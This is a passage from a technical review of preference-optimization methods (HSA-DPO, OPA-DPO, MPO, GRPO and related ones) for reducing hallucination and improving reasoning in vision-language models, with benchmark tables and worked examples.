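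The factor $S$ also stops shared text from cancelling. If both answers begin with the same text $u$, that text adds $(1-S)\,\rho(u,m)$ to the bracket. Training then makes the shared opening more likely when $S = 0.6$, much as supervised fine-tuning would, but less likely when $S = 1.2$, even if the opening is entirely true.

In the ablation on LLaVA-1.5, the severity factor mattered much less than the detector:

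| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |
| Same pairs, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4V feedback on whole answers | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |

The rewriting model could evidently remove errors that the detector had marked, but it rarely found them by itself. The severity factor improved the Object HalBench result by about four descriptions out of 300.

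In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) re-examined the method with the 8,386 released pairs and LLaVA-1.5 7B. They also tested whether checking the pairs would help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini judged each pair, and the researchers kept it if at least one judge approved. When both judges rejected a pair, LLaVA-1.5 7B tried to repair the chosen answer, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the result.

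When the prompt contained only instructions, the judges approved 93% of the pairs, and 244 repairs passed the check. Adding two worked examples lowered the approval rate to 85% and raised the number of passing repairs to 746, so the number of pairs judged faulty depends heavily on the prompt. The final sets had 8,062 and 7,874 pairs, respectively.

For the judged pairs, they used severity as a margin instead of a factor:

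$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w,m) - \rho(y_l,m) - \lambda\bar{S}]\big)$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the severity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The shared opening cancels again. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin has very little effect. At the first training step, it raises a pair's weight from 0.500 to 0.512 for a major error and to 0.504 for a minor one.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage |
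|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.7% | 25.2% | 49.9% |
| HSA-DPO | 38.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% |
| Judged pairs and margin | 36.0% | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| Same, with examples in the prompt | 40.3% | 26.9% | 50.4% |

The results of HSA-DPO and ordinary DPO on Object HalBench differ by a single description. Alqahtani and colleagues ran each version once and changed the filtering, the repairs and the loss together, so the small differences for the judged pairs are hard to interpret. Their improvements over the untrained model are much smaller than those Xiao and colleagues reported, and they don't explain why. One possible reason is a difference in models, since Peng and colleagues list the original HSA-DPO results under LLaVA-1.5 13B.

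Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measure severity partly by how firmly the model believes its error. Their method, HD-DPO, shows the model one of its own false sentences and asks whether it contains a hallucination. The sentence scores 0.5 if the model recognises the error at once, 1 if it needs GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still doesn't recognise the error. A second score starts at 1, rises by 0.5 for each additional type of error, and is 20% higher if an object is wrong. The product of the two scores is the sentence's severity $w_j$. With $t_j$ for the length of a false sentence in tokens, the description gets

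$$s = \frac{\sum_j t_j\, w_j}{\sum_j t_j}$$

The invented bicycle would give $s = 0.6$, 1.2 or 1.8, depending on the model's answers. The sums cover only false sentences, so adding true ones doesn't lower the severity as it does in HSA-DPO. The loss uses $s$ in the same place as $S$, and the method also scales the image features of the affected regions by $s$.

Xu and colleagues selected the 5,000 images for which noise changed LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions most. Ordinary DPO on 5,000 random images lowered $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 47.3 to 6.1. Selecting the images lowered it to 5.6, the severity factor lowered it to 4.5, and the scaled image features lowered it to 4.1. The severity factor gave a larger gain on MMHal-Bench, where it raised the score from 2.37 to 2.51. In all these experiments, finding and correcting the errors mattered far more than grading their severity.

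### Fewer errors and fewer objects

OPA-DPO cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 34.7% to 11.6%, while coverage of the annotated objects fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. A rough calculation suggests that training removed mostly false objects, along with a few true ones. If invented objects occur independently, a hallucination rate of $h$ corresponds to an average of $-\log(1-h)$ invented objects per description. This average fell from 0.43 to 0.12, a 71% drop, while coverage fell by only 7% of its original value. If the model had dropped real and invented objects at the same rate, coverage would have fallen to about 15%.

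The loss of coverage varies with the pairs and the model:

| Model | Training | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | OPA-DPO | 34.7% → 11.6% | 51.6% → 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DPO on HSA-DPO's pairs | 35.9% → 25.2% | 51.7% → 49.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | HSA-DPO | 31.0% → 19.0% | 53.2% → 52.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | DPO on pairs from the HSA-DPO pipeline | 31.0% → 19.7% | 53.2% → 53.2% |
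| Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie | 31.0% → 29.0% | 53.2% → 55.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | HDPO, low-attention pairs only | 35.1% → 32.0% | 51.8% → 57.3% |
| Idefics2 8B | mDPO | 7.6% → 6.2% | 36.5% → 37.7% |

Coverage rose most when the chosen answers were detailed. HDPO took them from GPT-4V's long descriptions, and Silkie selected them using ratings that included helpfulness. Both reduced hallucination only slightly, but Qwen-VL-Chat trained with ordinary DPO achieved a large reduction without losing any coverage.

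Idefics2, the newest model in the table, dates from 2024 and names few objects to begin with. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues found that ordinary DPO also raised its coverage slightly, to 37.4%, but increased its hallucination rate to 8.1%.

For SENTINEL, Peng and colleagues report AMBER's hallucination scores but not its coverage. They used GPT-4o mini to rate how detailed the descriptions were, and LLaVA-1.5 7B's average rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10. The rating prompt includes the description but no image, so the ratings can't account for visible objects that the description omits. In one published example, the model's description of a bathroom before SENTINEL training includes a bathtub, a sink and a shower. After training, its description includes two sinks, as GPT-4V's does, but leaves out the shower, which GPT-4V's includes.

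### What the chosen description should contain

Whether it pays to mention an uncertain object depends on how a judge scores the descriptions. Suppose the judge adds $a$ points for every true detail and subtracts $b$ points for every false one. Mentioning an object that is present with probability $q$ then changes the expected score by $aq - b(1-q)$, which is positive when

$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

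RLAIF-V's score only counts errors, so $a$ is 0 and the threshold is 1. Mentioning any object that might be absent lowers the expected score, so the safest description contains almost no detail. If a false detail instead lowered the score three times as much as a true one raised it, the threshold would be 0.75.

Constructed pairs reward or discourage detail through the content of the chosen answer. After the first two sentences about the woman on the bench, a developer could choose among these pairs:

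| Chosen continuation | Rejected continuation | What the pair favours |
|---|---|---|
| A brown dog lies at her feet. | A bicycle leans against the bench. | A true object over a false one |
| The woman looks relaxed. | A bicycle leans against the bench. | A vague remark over a false object |
| The description ends. | A bicycle leans against the bench. | Stopping over a false object |
| A brown dog lies at her feet. | The woman looks relaxed. | A true object over a vague remark |

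All the pairs with the bicycle teach the model to be accurate, but only the one with the dog also teaches it to describe something else in the image. SENTINEL's rules would accept "The woman looks relaxed" as a chosen sentence, because the woman is visible. They even favour sentences that mention an object from the opening again. When Peng and colleagues tested chosen sentences that mention only new objects, the hallucination rate was almost the same (4.6% instead of 4.3%), but the MM-Vet score was lower (31.6 instead of 32.6). The experiment doesn't show how either choice affects coverage.

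Corrections can discourage detail in the same way. Alqahtani and colleagues gave their judges an example of an acceptable chosen answer that changes "a red umbrella" to "an umbrella" because the colour was wrong. Giving the right colour would have corrected the error without losing a detail.

A chosen description that teaches both accuracy and completeness should therefore keep every true statement from the rejected one, replace false statements instead of deleting them, and add a visible detail that the rejected one omits. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), the vision-language model corrects its own description, then adds missing details. Its instructions forbid mentioning any object already identified as a hallucination, but they cover only known errors, so the added details need checking too. The researchers repeated the generation and filtering three times for LLaVA-1.5 7B and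 five times for the 13B version to get enough good descriptions.

The additions also have to be details that the model can detect in the image. Otherwise training may raise both coverage and hallucination, as the pairs from noisy images did in HDPO's comparison. Pairs like the last one in the table, in which both answers are true but one contains more detail, would reward detail separately from accuracy. A developer would have to keep the two answers about equally long, or the model could learn to favor longer answers.

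## Pairs for multi-step reasoning about images

A solution to a geometry problem or chart question can be hundreds of words long, but it often ends in a number or letter that a program can compare with a known answer. Developers can therefore sort a model's solutions into right and wrong ones without a judge that understands the image. The errors in these pairs come from the model itself, whereas POVID has GPT-4V write the errors in its reasoning pairs.

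Open models of 2024 struggled with long solutions. InternVL2-8B scored 58.3% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, when it gave only the answer, and 56.8% when it reasoned first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, blame supervised fine-tuning. During that training, the model always predicts the next word of a correct text, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes, and this difference matters more as solutions get longer.

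### Sorting solutions by their result

MMPR, a dataset built to train the InternVL2 models, contains about 3 million preference pairs. About 2.5 million of these come from questions with a known answer. For each question, InternVL2 models write up to 32 solutions at a temperature of 1.0, each meant to end with a marked final answer. Solutions that reach the known answer can be used as chosen responses, and all others, including those that never state a clear result, can be used as rejected ones. If $k$ of $n$ solutions are right, there are $k(n-k)$ possible pairs, so 8 right solutions out of 32 would allow 192. MMPR uses at most 15 pairs per question, so the 2.5 million pairs cover at least about 167,000 questions.

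The questions come from existing datasets on science, charts, mathematics and text in images. Wang and colleagues left out general questions about photographs and documents because the known answers to these are often a single word or phrase. A program that compares text would mark a synonym or a full sentence as wrong, so a good answer would become the rejected one in a pair.

Rejected solutions average 351 tokens and chosen ones 300, so the model can lower its loss a little by writing less. The longest rejected solution has 4,097 tokens, twice as many as the longest chosen one. Solutions that ramble without reaching a result may explain part of the difference.

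### Continuing an answer without the image

For questions without a checkable answer, MMPR uses Dropout Next-Token Prediction (DropoutNTP). The answer the model gives with the image becomes the chosen one. To produce the rejected answer, the method cuts the chosen answer in half and has the model complete the first half without the image. In one published pair, about the toppings on a pizza, both answers begin with tomatoes, artichokes and cheese. The chosen answer then mentions a green sauce that may be pesto, while the rejected one adds green peppers, olives and onions.

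This method produced about 750,000 pairs. It assumes, without checking, that the answer written with the image is better. In another published pair, the question is whether two magnets attract or repel. The chosen answer puts the north pole on the left of both magnets, concludes that like poles face each other, and answers "repel". If the magnets lie end to end, those positions would make them attract. The rejected answer also says "repel", but the pole positions it gives do imply repulsion.

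On average, though, the pairs work well. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts and chosen answers from RLAIF-V's data and replaced only the rejected answers, so their comparison of methods is fairer than most. They trained InternVL2-8B on each version.

| Rejected answers | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.4% | 40.6% |
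| POVID | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| SeVa | 9.1% | 39.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3% | 32.3% |
| DropoutNTP | 7.6% | 31.3% |

DropoutNTP does about as well as RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim ranking and needs 571 tokens per pair instead of 993. Wang and colleagues suggest that DropoutNTP beats POVID and SeVa because models have trained on plain text but rarely on damaged images, so a damaged image leads to much worse answers than a missing one. That would explain the result for noisy images, but not for POVID's GPT-4V edits. Keeping the first half of the answer worked better than keeping the first quarter (9.3% on Object HalBench) or the first three quarters (11.6%).

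### Three losses

DPO alone damaged InternVL2-8B's writing. After this training, 16.4% of its answers were so repetitive or garbled that a program could not extract a result. In one example, the model gives its answer and then writes empty step numbers until it reaches the length limit. Wang and colleagues found that DPO had lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected solutions, as in the third row of the worked example for the DPO loss.

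Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) therefore combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_q + \mathcal{L}_g$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the ordinary DPO loss, with $\beta = 0.1$. The quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$, from a method called BCO, considers each answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w,m) - \delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta - \beta\,\rho(y_l,m)\big)$$

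Here $\rho$ is again an answer's log-ratio, and $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier implicit rewards. The first part has the same form as mDPO's anchor, and the second pushes the rejected answer's reward below $\delta$. But if the rewards of all answers fall together, $\delta$ falls with them, so this loss doesn't prevent the decline. The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ prevents it. This is the supervised fine-tuning loss for the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens.

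With MPO, the share of answers without a usable result was 0.3%, and DPO with the generation loss was almost as good at 0.4%.

The ablations use M3CoT, a benchmark of reasoning questions from several subjects, with pairs from its own training questions. The table gives InternVL2-8B's accuracy.

| Training | Result only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen solutions | 65.7% | 68.5% |
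| DPO | 75.8% | 72.7% |
| DPO and generation loss | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| Quality loss | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| DPO and quality loss | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7% | 79.1% |

The rejected solutions clearly matter, since MPO beats training that only imitates the chosen ones by more than 10 points. It is less clear that all three losses are necessary. Wang and colleagues consider the generation loss essential for reasoning, and it does make DPO work, but adding it to the quality loss brings no improvement. It also lowers the accuracy of cDPO, a variant of DPO for noisy labels, from 76.8% to 74.2%. When they trained on all of MMPR, DPO with the generation loss beat MPO on M3CoT and MM-Vet but did worse on MathVista and MathVision.

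Accuracy also kept rising as the number of pairs grew from 10,000 to 100,000, even though they all came from the 7,861 questions in the M3CoT training set.

Training on all of MMPR raised InternVL2-8B's score from 58.3 to 67.0 on MathVista and from 20.4 to 25.7 on the harder MathVision. The 76B version's scores rose from 67.5 to 70.9 on MathVista and from 23.7 to 30.6 on MathVision. The 8B model's largest gain, from 59.3 to 79.2, was on M3CoT, whose training questions are part of MMPR.

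### A right answer from a misread chart

Suppose a bar chart shows 40 visitors to a museum on Monday and 60 on Tuesday. The question is how many more people came on Tuesday, and the known answer is 20. A model writes four solutions, each of which reads Monday's bar, then Tuesday's, and then subtracts:

| Solution | Monday | Tuesday | Result | Label from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 20 | Right |
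| B | 30 | 50 | 20 | Right |
| C | 40 | 60 | 10 | Wrong |
| D | 30 | 60 | 30 | Wrong |

Solution B reads both bars 10 too low, but the errors cancel in the subtraction. If B is the chosen answer and C the rejected one, they first differ in Monday's number, where the update raises the score of "30" and lowers that of "40", the correct reading. If D is rejected instead, both solutions misread Monday's bar in the same way, and the update favours "50" over the correct "60" for Tuesday. Only the pairs with A as the chosen answer train the model towards correct steps. Pairing A with D corrects the reading of Monday's bar, and pairing A with C corrects the subtraction.

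Such accidents do limited harm if misreadings usually lead to wrong results. Suppose 20 of 32 solutions read Monday's bar correctly, and 18 of them reach the correct answer of 20. The other 12 misread the bar, and 3 of them still reach that answer. In a random pair, the chosen solution has the right reading and the rejected one the wrong reading 70% of the time. The reverse happens in fewer than 3% of pairs. But a model that reads every bar 10 too low always gets the difference right, so labels based on the result never correct its reading. Labels from a question about the height of a single bar would.

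### Labels for each step

A person who checks every step against the chart and the earlier steps would find two errors in B and one each in C and D, so only A is fit to be a chosen answer. Step labels also make shorter pairs possible, similar to SENTINEL's sentence pairs. One such pair would contrast only "Monday's bar reaches 40" with "Monday's bar reaches 30".

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so researchers train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *VisualPRM* (2025) presents one for questions about images, trained on about 400,000 examples. It receives the image, the question and the solution one step at a time, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. *InternVL3* (2025) explains that the score for the whole solution is the average over the steps. Even a model that judged every step correctly would give A a score of 1, C and D two thirds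 each, and B one third. Pairing by this average alone would put C above B, although C's result is wrong. A developer can avoid this by choosing only solutions with a right result and no bad steps.

Step labels can also come from a program. *VRPRM* (2025) describes estimating them with Monte Carlo rollouts, which sample several continuations after a step and count how many reach the known answer. A wrong step can still score well under this method. After "Monday's bar reaches 30", perhaps 4 of 16 continuations arrive at 20, the known answer, so the step gets a low score of 0.25. After the second misreading, "Tuesday's bar reaches 50", all 16 may arrive at 20 because the second error cancels the first, so that step gets a perfect score.

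Models that judge single reasoning steps are still unreliable. The *VisualPRM* paper introduced VisualProcessBench, a test with 2,866 solutions and 26,950 human step labels. The *VRPRM* model reached an F1 score of 69.2 on it, 7 points above VisualPRM. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) reported 62.2 for its best method, though it averages the scores differently. The InternVL reports use VisualPRM after training to pick the best of several answers, and build their preference pairs with the MMPR method.

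### Preference pairs beside online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a program or another model scores them. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and turns each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

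Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Reports from 2025 on open vision-language models describe using MPO, GRPO or both. *InternVL3*, from April, applies MPO on about 300,000 pairs after supervised fine-tuning and has no online stage. *Skywork R1V2* (Chris, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, describes MPO guided by a reward model, followed by GRPO. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses MPO with 580,000 samples to improve answers outside reasoning. For some of these samples, the developers took a known correct answer and had another model, such as Qwen2.5-VL 72B, write the wrong one. For video models, the survey *Video-LMM Post-Training* (2025) finds DPO and GRPO more common than older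 reinforcement learning methods and lists models that use both.

*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison. Its online method is GSPO, which is related to GRPO but compares the old and new probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. All versions in the table start from the same 8B model, and the scores are averages over seven reasoning benchmarks.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPU hours | Average score |
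|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one pass | 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two passes | 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO alone gains 2.7 points, almost three quarters of the 3.7 gained from one pass of GSPO alone, in about a twentieth of the time. Using both gains 6.7 points, so the gains are roughly additive. A short MPO stage before the first pass of GSPO is a better use of computing time than a second pass.

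The conditions don't match completely, since MPO used about 200,000 pairs and GSPO about 70,000 questions, some of them from additional datasets. The researchers also reused existing solutions for the pairs, so the 300 hours probably don't include the time to write them. Reuse does save time, though, because several models can train on the same pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a study of text-only models, also lists the ability to use another model's answers as an advantage of DPO. But it notes that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

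The combination raised the average score of all eight InternVL3.5 models tested, which had 1 to 241 billion parameters. MPO added 1.7 to 3.7 points, and the online stage added another 2.9 to 9.6. But on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, the online stage lowered the scores of five of the eight models.

Preference pairs can also be built online, during training. In *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025), the model writes new reasoning paths, scores them itself and learns from the resulting pairs with DPO. OViP similarly generates its rejected images online.

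### Scoring answers during training

Online training still depends on a mix of right and wrong solutions. With rewards of 1 and 0 and groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of a right one | Advantage of a wrong one | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

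The model learns nothing under either method from a question it always or never solves. This happens more often when groups are small. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight solutions contain a correct one, compared with 48% of sets of 32.

For InternVL3.5's online stage, the developers selected questions that the model had answered correctly in 20% to 80% of the stored solutions. But as a model improves during training, questions that were once useful become too easy. For Skywork R1V2, the share of samples with a nonzero advantage fell from about 60% at the start of training to under 40% later. Chris and colleagues therefore store samples with large advantages and reuse them, as *VL-Rethinker* (2025) also does. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) drops groups with identical rewards and replays individual answers from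 the others, discarding the oldest when its store is full. Reusing stored answers makes online training a little more like training on fixed pairs, because some answers again come from an earlier version of the model. None of these methods helps with questions that the model never solves, which need a correct solution from another source.

Errors by the program that checks results also carry over to online training. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so the questions it guesses on pass the 20% to 80% filter. If two of eight guesses are right, each of those two gets an advantage of 1.73. As with wrong labels in fixed pairs, systematic errors do more harm than random ones like these. A checker that rejects "one half" when the known answer is 0.5 trains the model to avoid writing fractions in words. Fixed pairs contain a limited number of such errors, and a developer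 can look for them before training. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers and can drift toward wrong answers that the checker accepts. The InternVL3.5 report lists lower exposure to this problem as one benefit of its MPO stage.

The misread chart also remains a problem. *AVATAR* (2025), which concerns video, criticises GRPO for giving every part of a solution the same credit, so in solution B the two misreadings would become more likely along with the correct subtraction. Such rewards also don't penalise invented details that leave the result unchanged. Chris and colleagues observed more hallucination when training emphasised visual reasoning too much. They suspect that such reasoning makes the model fill gaps between the things it sees, and they adjusted the reward thresholds during training to limit the effect.

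## Whether the model would have written the answers itself

Online training uses answers that the current model writes, whereas fixed pairs can contain text that it would almost never write. In the RLAIF-V experiments, LLaVA-1.5 7B learned less when human corrections replaced its own chosen answers, even though the corrections were more accurate. Yang and colleagues, who developed OPA-DPO, argue that a model trained with DPO learns poorly from a chosen answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability, which may explain this result.

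### Two arguments about unlikely answers

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can never learn an answer whose probability under the reference model approaches zero. DPO's objective penalises a divergence to which each answer $y$ contributes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x,m)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)}$. If the trained model gives such an answer some fixed probability, the answer's contribution grows without limit, and so does the divergence.

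This describes a limit that real models don't reach, because a language model gives every token, and therefore every answer, some probability. The penalty also grows slowly as the reference model's probability for an answer falls. Raising an answer to a probability of 1% adds 0.18 to the divergence if its probability under the reference model was $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and 1.1 if it was $10^{-50}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective subtracts only a tenth of these amounts.

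A weaker version of the argument does hold. In the best model according to DPO's derivation, the odds of two answers are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x,m)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x,m)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,m)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,m,y_w)-r(x,m,y_l)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the chosen answer starts out 485 million times less likely than the rejected one, it needs a reward advantage of 2 to become equally likely. The loss for a constructed pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so enough training would eventually make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one, but in practice training stops much earlier.

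The other argument, from Yang and colleagues, is that a single update can raise the log-ratio of an unlikely chosen answer so much that the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 towards zero, while the answer remains too unlikely for the model to write. Suppose a correction contains ten words to which the model gives a probability of 0.0001 each, and training raises each to 0.01. Their log-ratios add up to 46, so the margin is 4.6 and the weight falls to 0.01, although the model would still produce each corrected word only once in a hundred tries.

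*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger version, in which the chosen answer's implicit reward becomes infinite because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is in the denominator. That can't happen at the start of training, when every log-ratio is 0 however unlikely the answer is. The weight can vanish only after the model's probabilities have changed.

### What happened to 200 corrected answers

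Yang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. DPO alone hardly changed it, but OPA-DPO, which adds supervised fine-tuning before DPO, clearly raised it.

The result supports their claim that DPO alone didn't teach the model to write these answers, but it doesn't fit their gradient argument. If the chosen answers hardly became more likely, their rewards stayed small and can't have pushed the weights to zero. For example, if the rejected answer's probability stayed the same, an average rise of 0.05 per token would add only 0.5 to the margin of a 100-token answer and leave a weight of 0.38. The weights could instead have fallen because the rejected answers became less likely, or the training may have been too gentle.

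The average divergence per token, measured on the same 200 answers, points towards gentle training:

| Models compared | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone and the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Fine-tuned model and the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| OPA-DPO and the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| OPA-DPO and the original model | 0.371 | 0.261 |

DPO changed the model very little with or without prior fine-tuning, and slightly less with it. Most of the change came from the fine-tuning stage, whose peak learning rate was 20 times that of OPA-DPO's DPO stage. Running DPO alone at a higher learning rate would help show whether it can't teach the model the corrected answers or just needs larger updates to do so.

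### How OPA-DPO works

OPA-DPO starts with 4,800 images and their prompts from RLAIF-V's dataset, and treats the chosen answers as trusted. The model writes its own answer to each prompt. It samples only from fairly probable tokens, so that the answers show its usual errors.

GPT-4V then receives the image, the prompt, the model's answer and the trusted answer. It copies each sentence, scores it for hallucination and changes as little as possible in the wrong ones. In one example, GPT-4V changed the model's potted plant to a vase of flowers on a mantelpiece. GPT-4V also added a sentence about the room's Christmas decorations, so a revision can contain details that the original answer left out. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-4V's feedback in this example also contains hallucinations.

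In the third step, the model trains on the revised and the trusted answers for two epochs with supervised fine-tuning, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. The revised answers are more on-policy after this step because the reference model has learned to imitate them.

The last step is four epochs of preference training with the loss

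$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPA-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The answer loss trains the model to prefer both the trusted and the revised answer to its original one. The other two losses follow mDPO, with 30% of the pixels masked in the rejected image. Sentence weights are supposed to concentrate the updates on errors and their corrections, but the published weights are 2.5 for a sentence without hallucination and 1.0 for a completely hallucinated one, which seems to do the opposite.

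The added losses affect repetition as well as hallucination. Without the image contrast, LLaVA-1.5 7B got stuck repeating a sentence or phrase in 15.7% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% with the full method.

### What the fine-tuning stage adds

The main ablation removes the fine-tuning stage but keeps the 4,800 samples. The table gives the share of descriptions with a hallucination.

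| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Both | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

Adding the fine-tuning stage to DPO roughly halves the hallucination rate for both the 7B and 13B models on AMBER and Object HalBench. Fine-tuning lowers the rate by itself, but it also seems to make DPO more effective, because in three of the four cases DPO removes a larger share of the remaining hallucinations after fine-tuning than without it. On AMBER, DPO lowers the 7B model's rate by 35% without fine-tuning and by 50% after it, and the 13B model's rate by 14% and 40%. On Object HalBench, the 13B model shows the same pattern, but the 7B model's reduction is 59% without fine-tuning and 54% after it.

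The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen answers' probability, because fine-tuning also gives the model two more epochs of training, shows it thousands of accurate answers and changes the reference model. A better control would fine-tune on equally accurate answers to other prompts, which would give the model similar training without directly making the chosen answers in the pairs more likely.

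Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, come closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the chosen answer. They trained LLaVA-1.6 7B on 5,000 pairs whose chosen answers came either from GPT-4V or from the weaker LLaVA-1.5 7B, a relative of the model in training. GPT-4 made each rejected answer by adding errors to the chosen one. On a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge also gets the image, the model scored 3.02 with GPT-4V's answers and 3.01 with LLaVA's, while scores on POPE and MM-Vet were slightly higher with LLaVA's. Chosen answers from an unrelated model may therefore do little harm when both answers in a pair share the same style.

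The same paper suggests another reason why corrected answers can be hard to learn from. The edited text is the rejected answer in POVID's pairs and the chosen one in RLHF-V's. A reward model trained on POVID ordered 99% of other POVID pairs correctly but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. One trained on RLHF-V ordered 86% of RLHF-V pairs correctly but only 12% of POVID pairs. Each model did much worse on the other dataset than random guessing, which would score 50%, so both had probably learned to recognise edited text. DPO could learn the same shortcut from corrections, even if the corrected answers weren't especially unlikely.

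### Errors the model never makes

The probability of the rejected answer matters for a different reason. In the earlier example of the photograph of four planes, the model might give "five" a probability of 60% after "There are" and "six" only 0.1%. The table shows what happens if training raises the score of "four" by 1 and lowers the score of the rejected word by 1.

| | "four" | "five" | "six" |
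|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 0.1% |
| After a pair that rejects "six" | 54% | 40% | 0.02% |
| After a pair that rejects "five" | 72% | 19% | 0.1% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, both pairs reach a margin of 0.2 at this word, so they have the same loss. The pair that rejects "six" still helps, but nearly all its effect comes from making "four" more likely, which supervised fine-tuning could also do.

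Amirloo and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They kept the images, prompts and chosen answers of 5,000 POVID pairs, but replaced the errors GPT-4V had inserted with errors made by LLaVA-1.6 7B, the model in training. Their method, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), hides about 99% of the image's visual tokens from the model and has it complete each sentence of the chosen answer from its beginning. If the result is too similar to the chosen answer, the model tries again.

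| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judged with the image | LLaVA-Bench | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4V's edits | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.8% |
| Model's own, written before training | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.6% |
| Model's own, written during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.1% |

Using the model's own errors as rejected answers led to more complete descriptions and higher LLaVA-Bench scores. It gave no consistent advantage on MMHal-Bench, where errors the model wrote before training did worse than GPT-4V's edits. BDHS only partly tests on-policy rejected answers, because the model writes these answers with almost the whole image hidden.

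### ViPSy: both answers from the model, with hints

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) presents ViPSy, in which the model being trained writes both answers, as in RLAIF-V, but with hints about what the image contains. To produce the hints, the model first describes a photograph eight times, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws a new picture from each description. Qwen2.5-VL 72B then compares each picture with the photograph and lists the objects they share. It combines the eight lists into one, called the cue, on the assumption that objects that keep recurring are really in the photograph.

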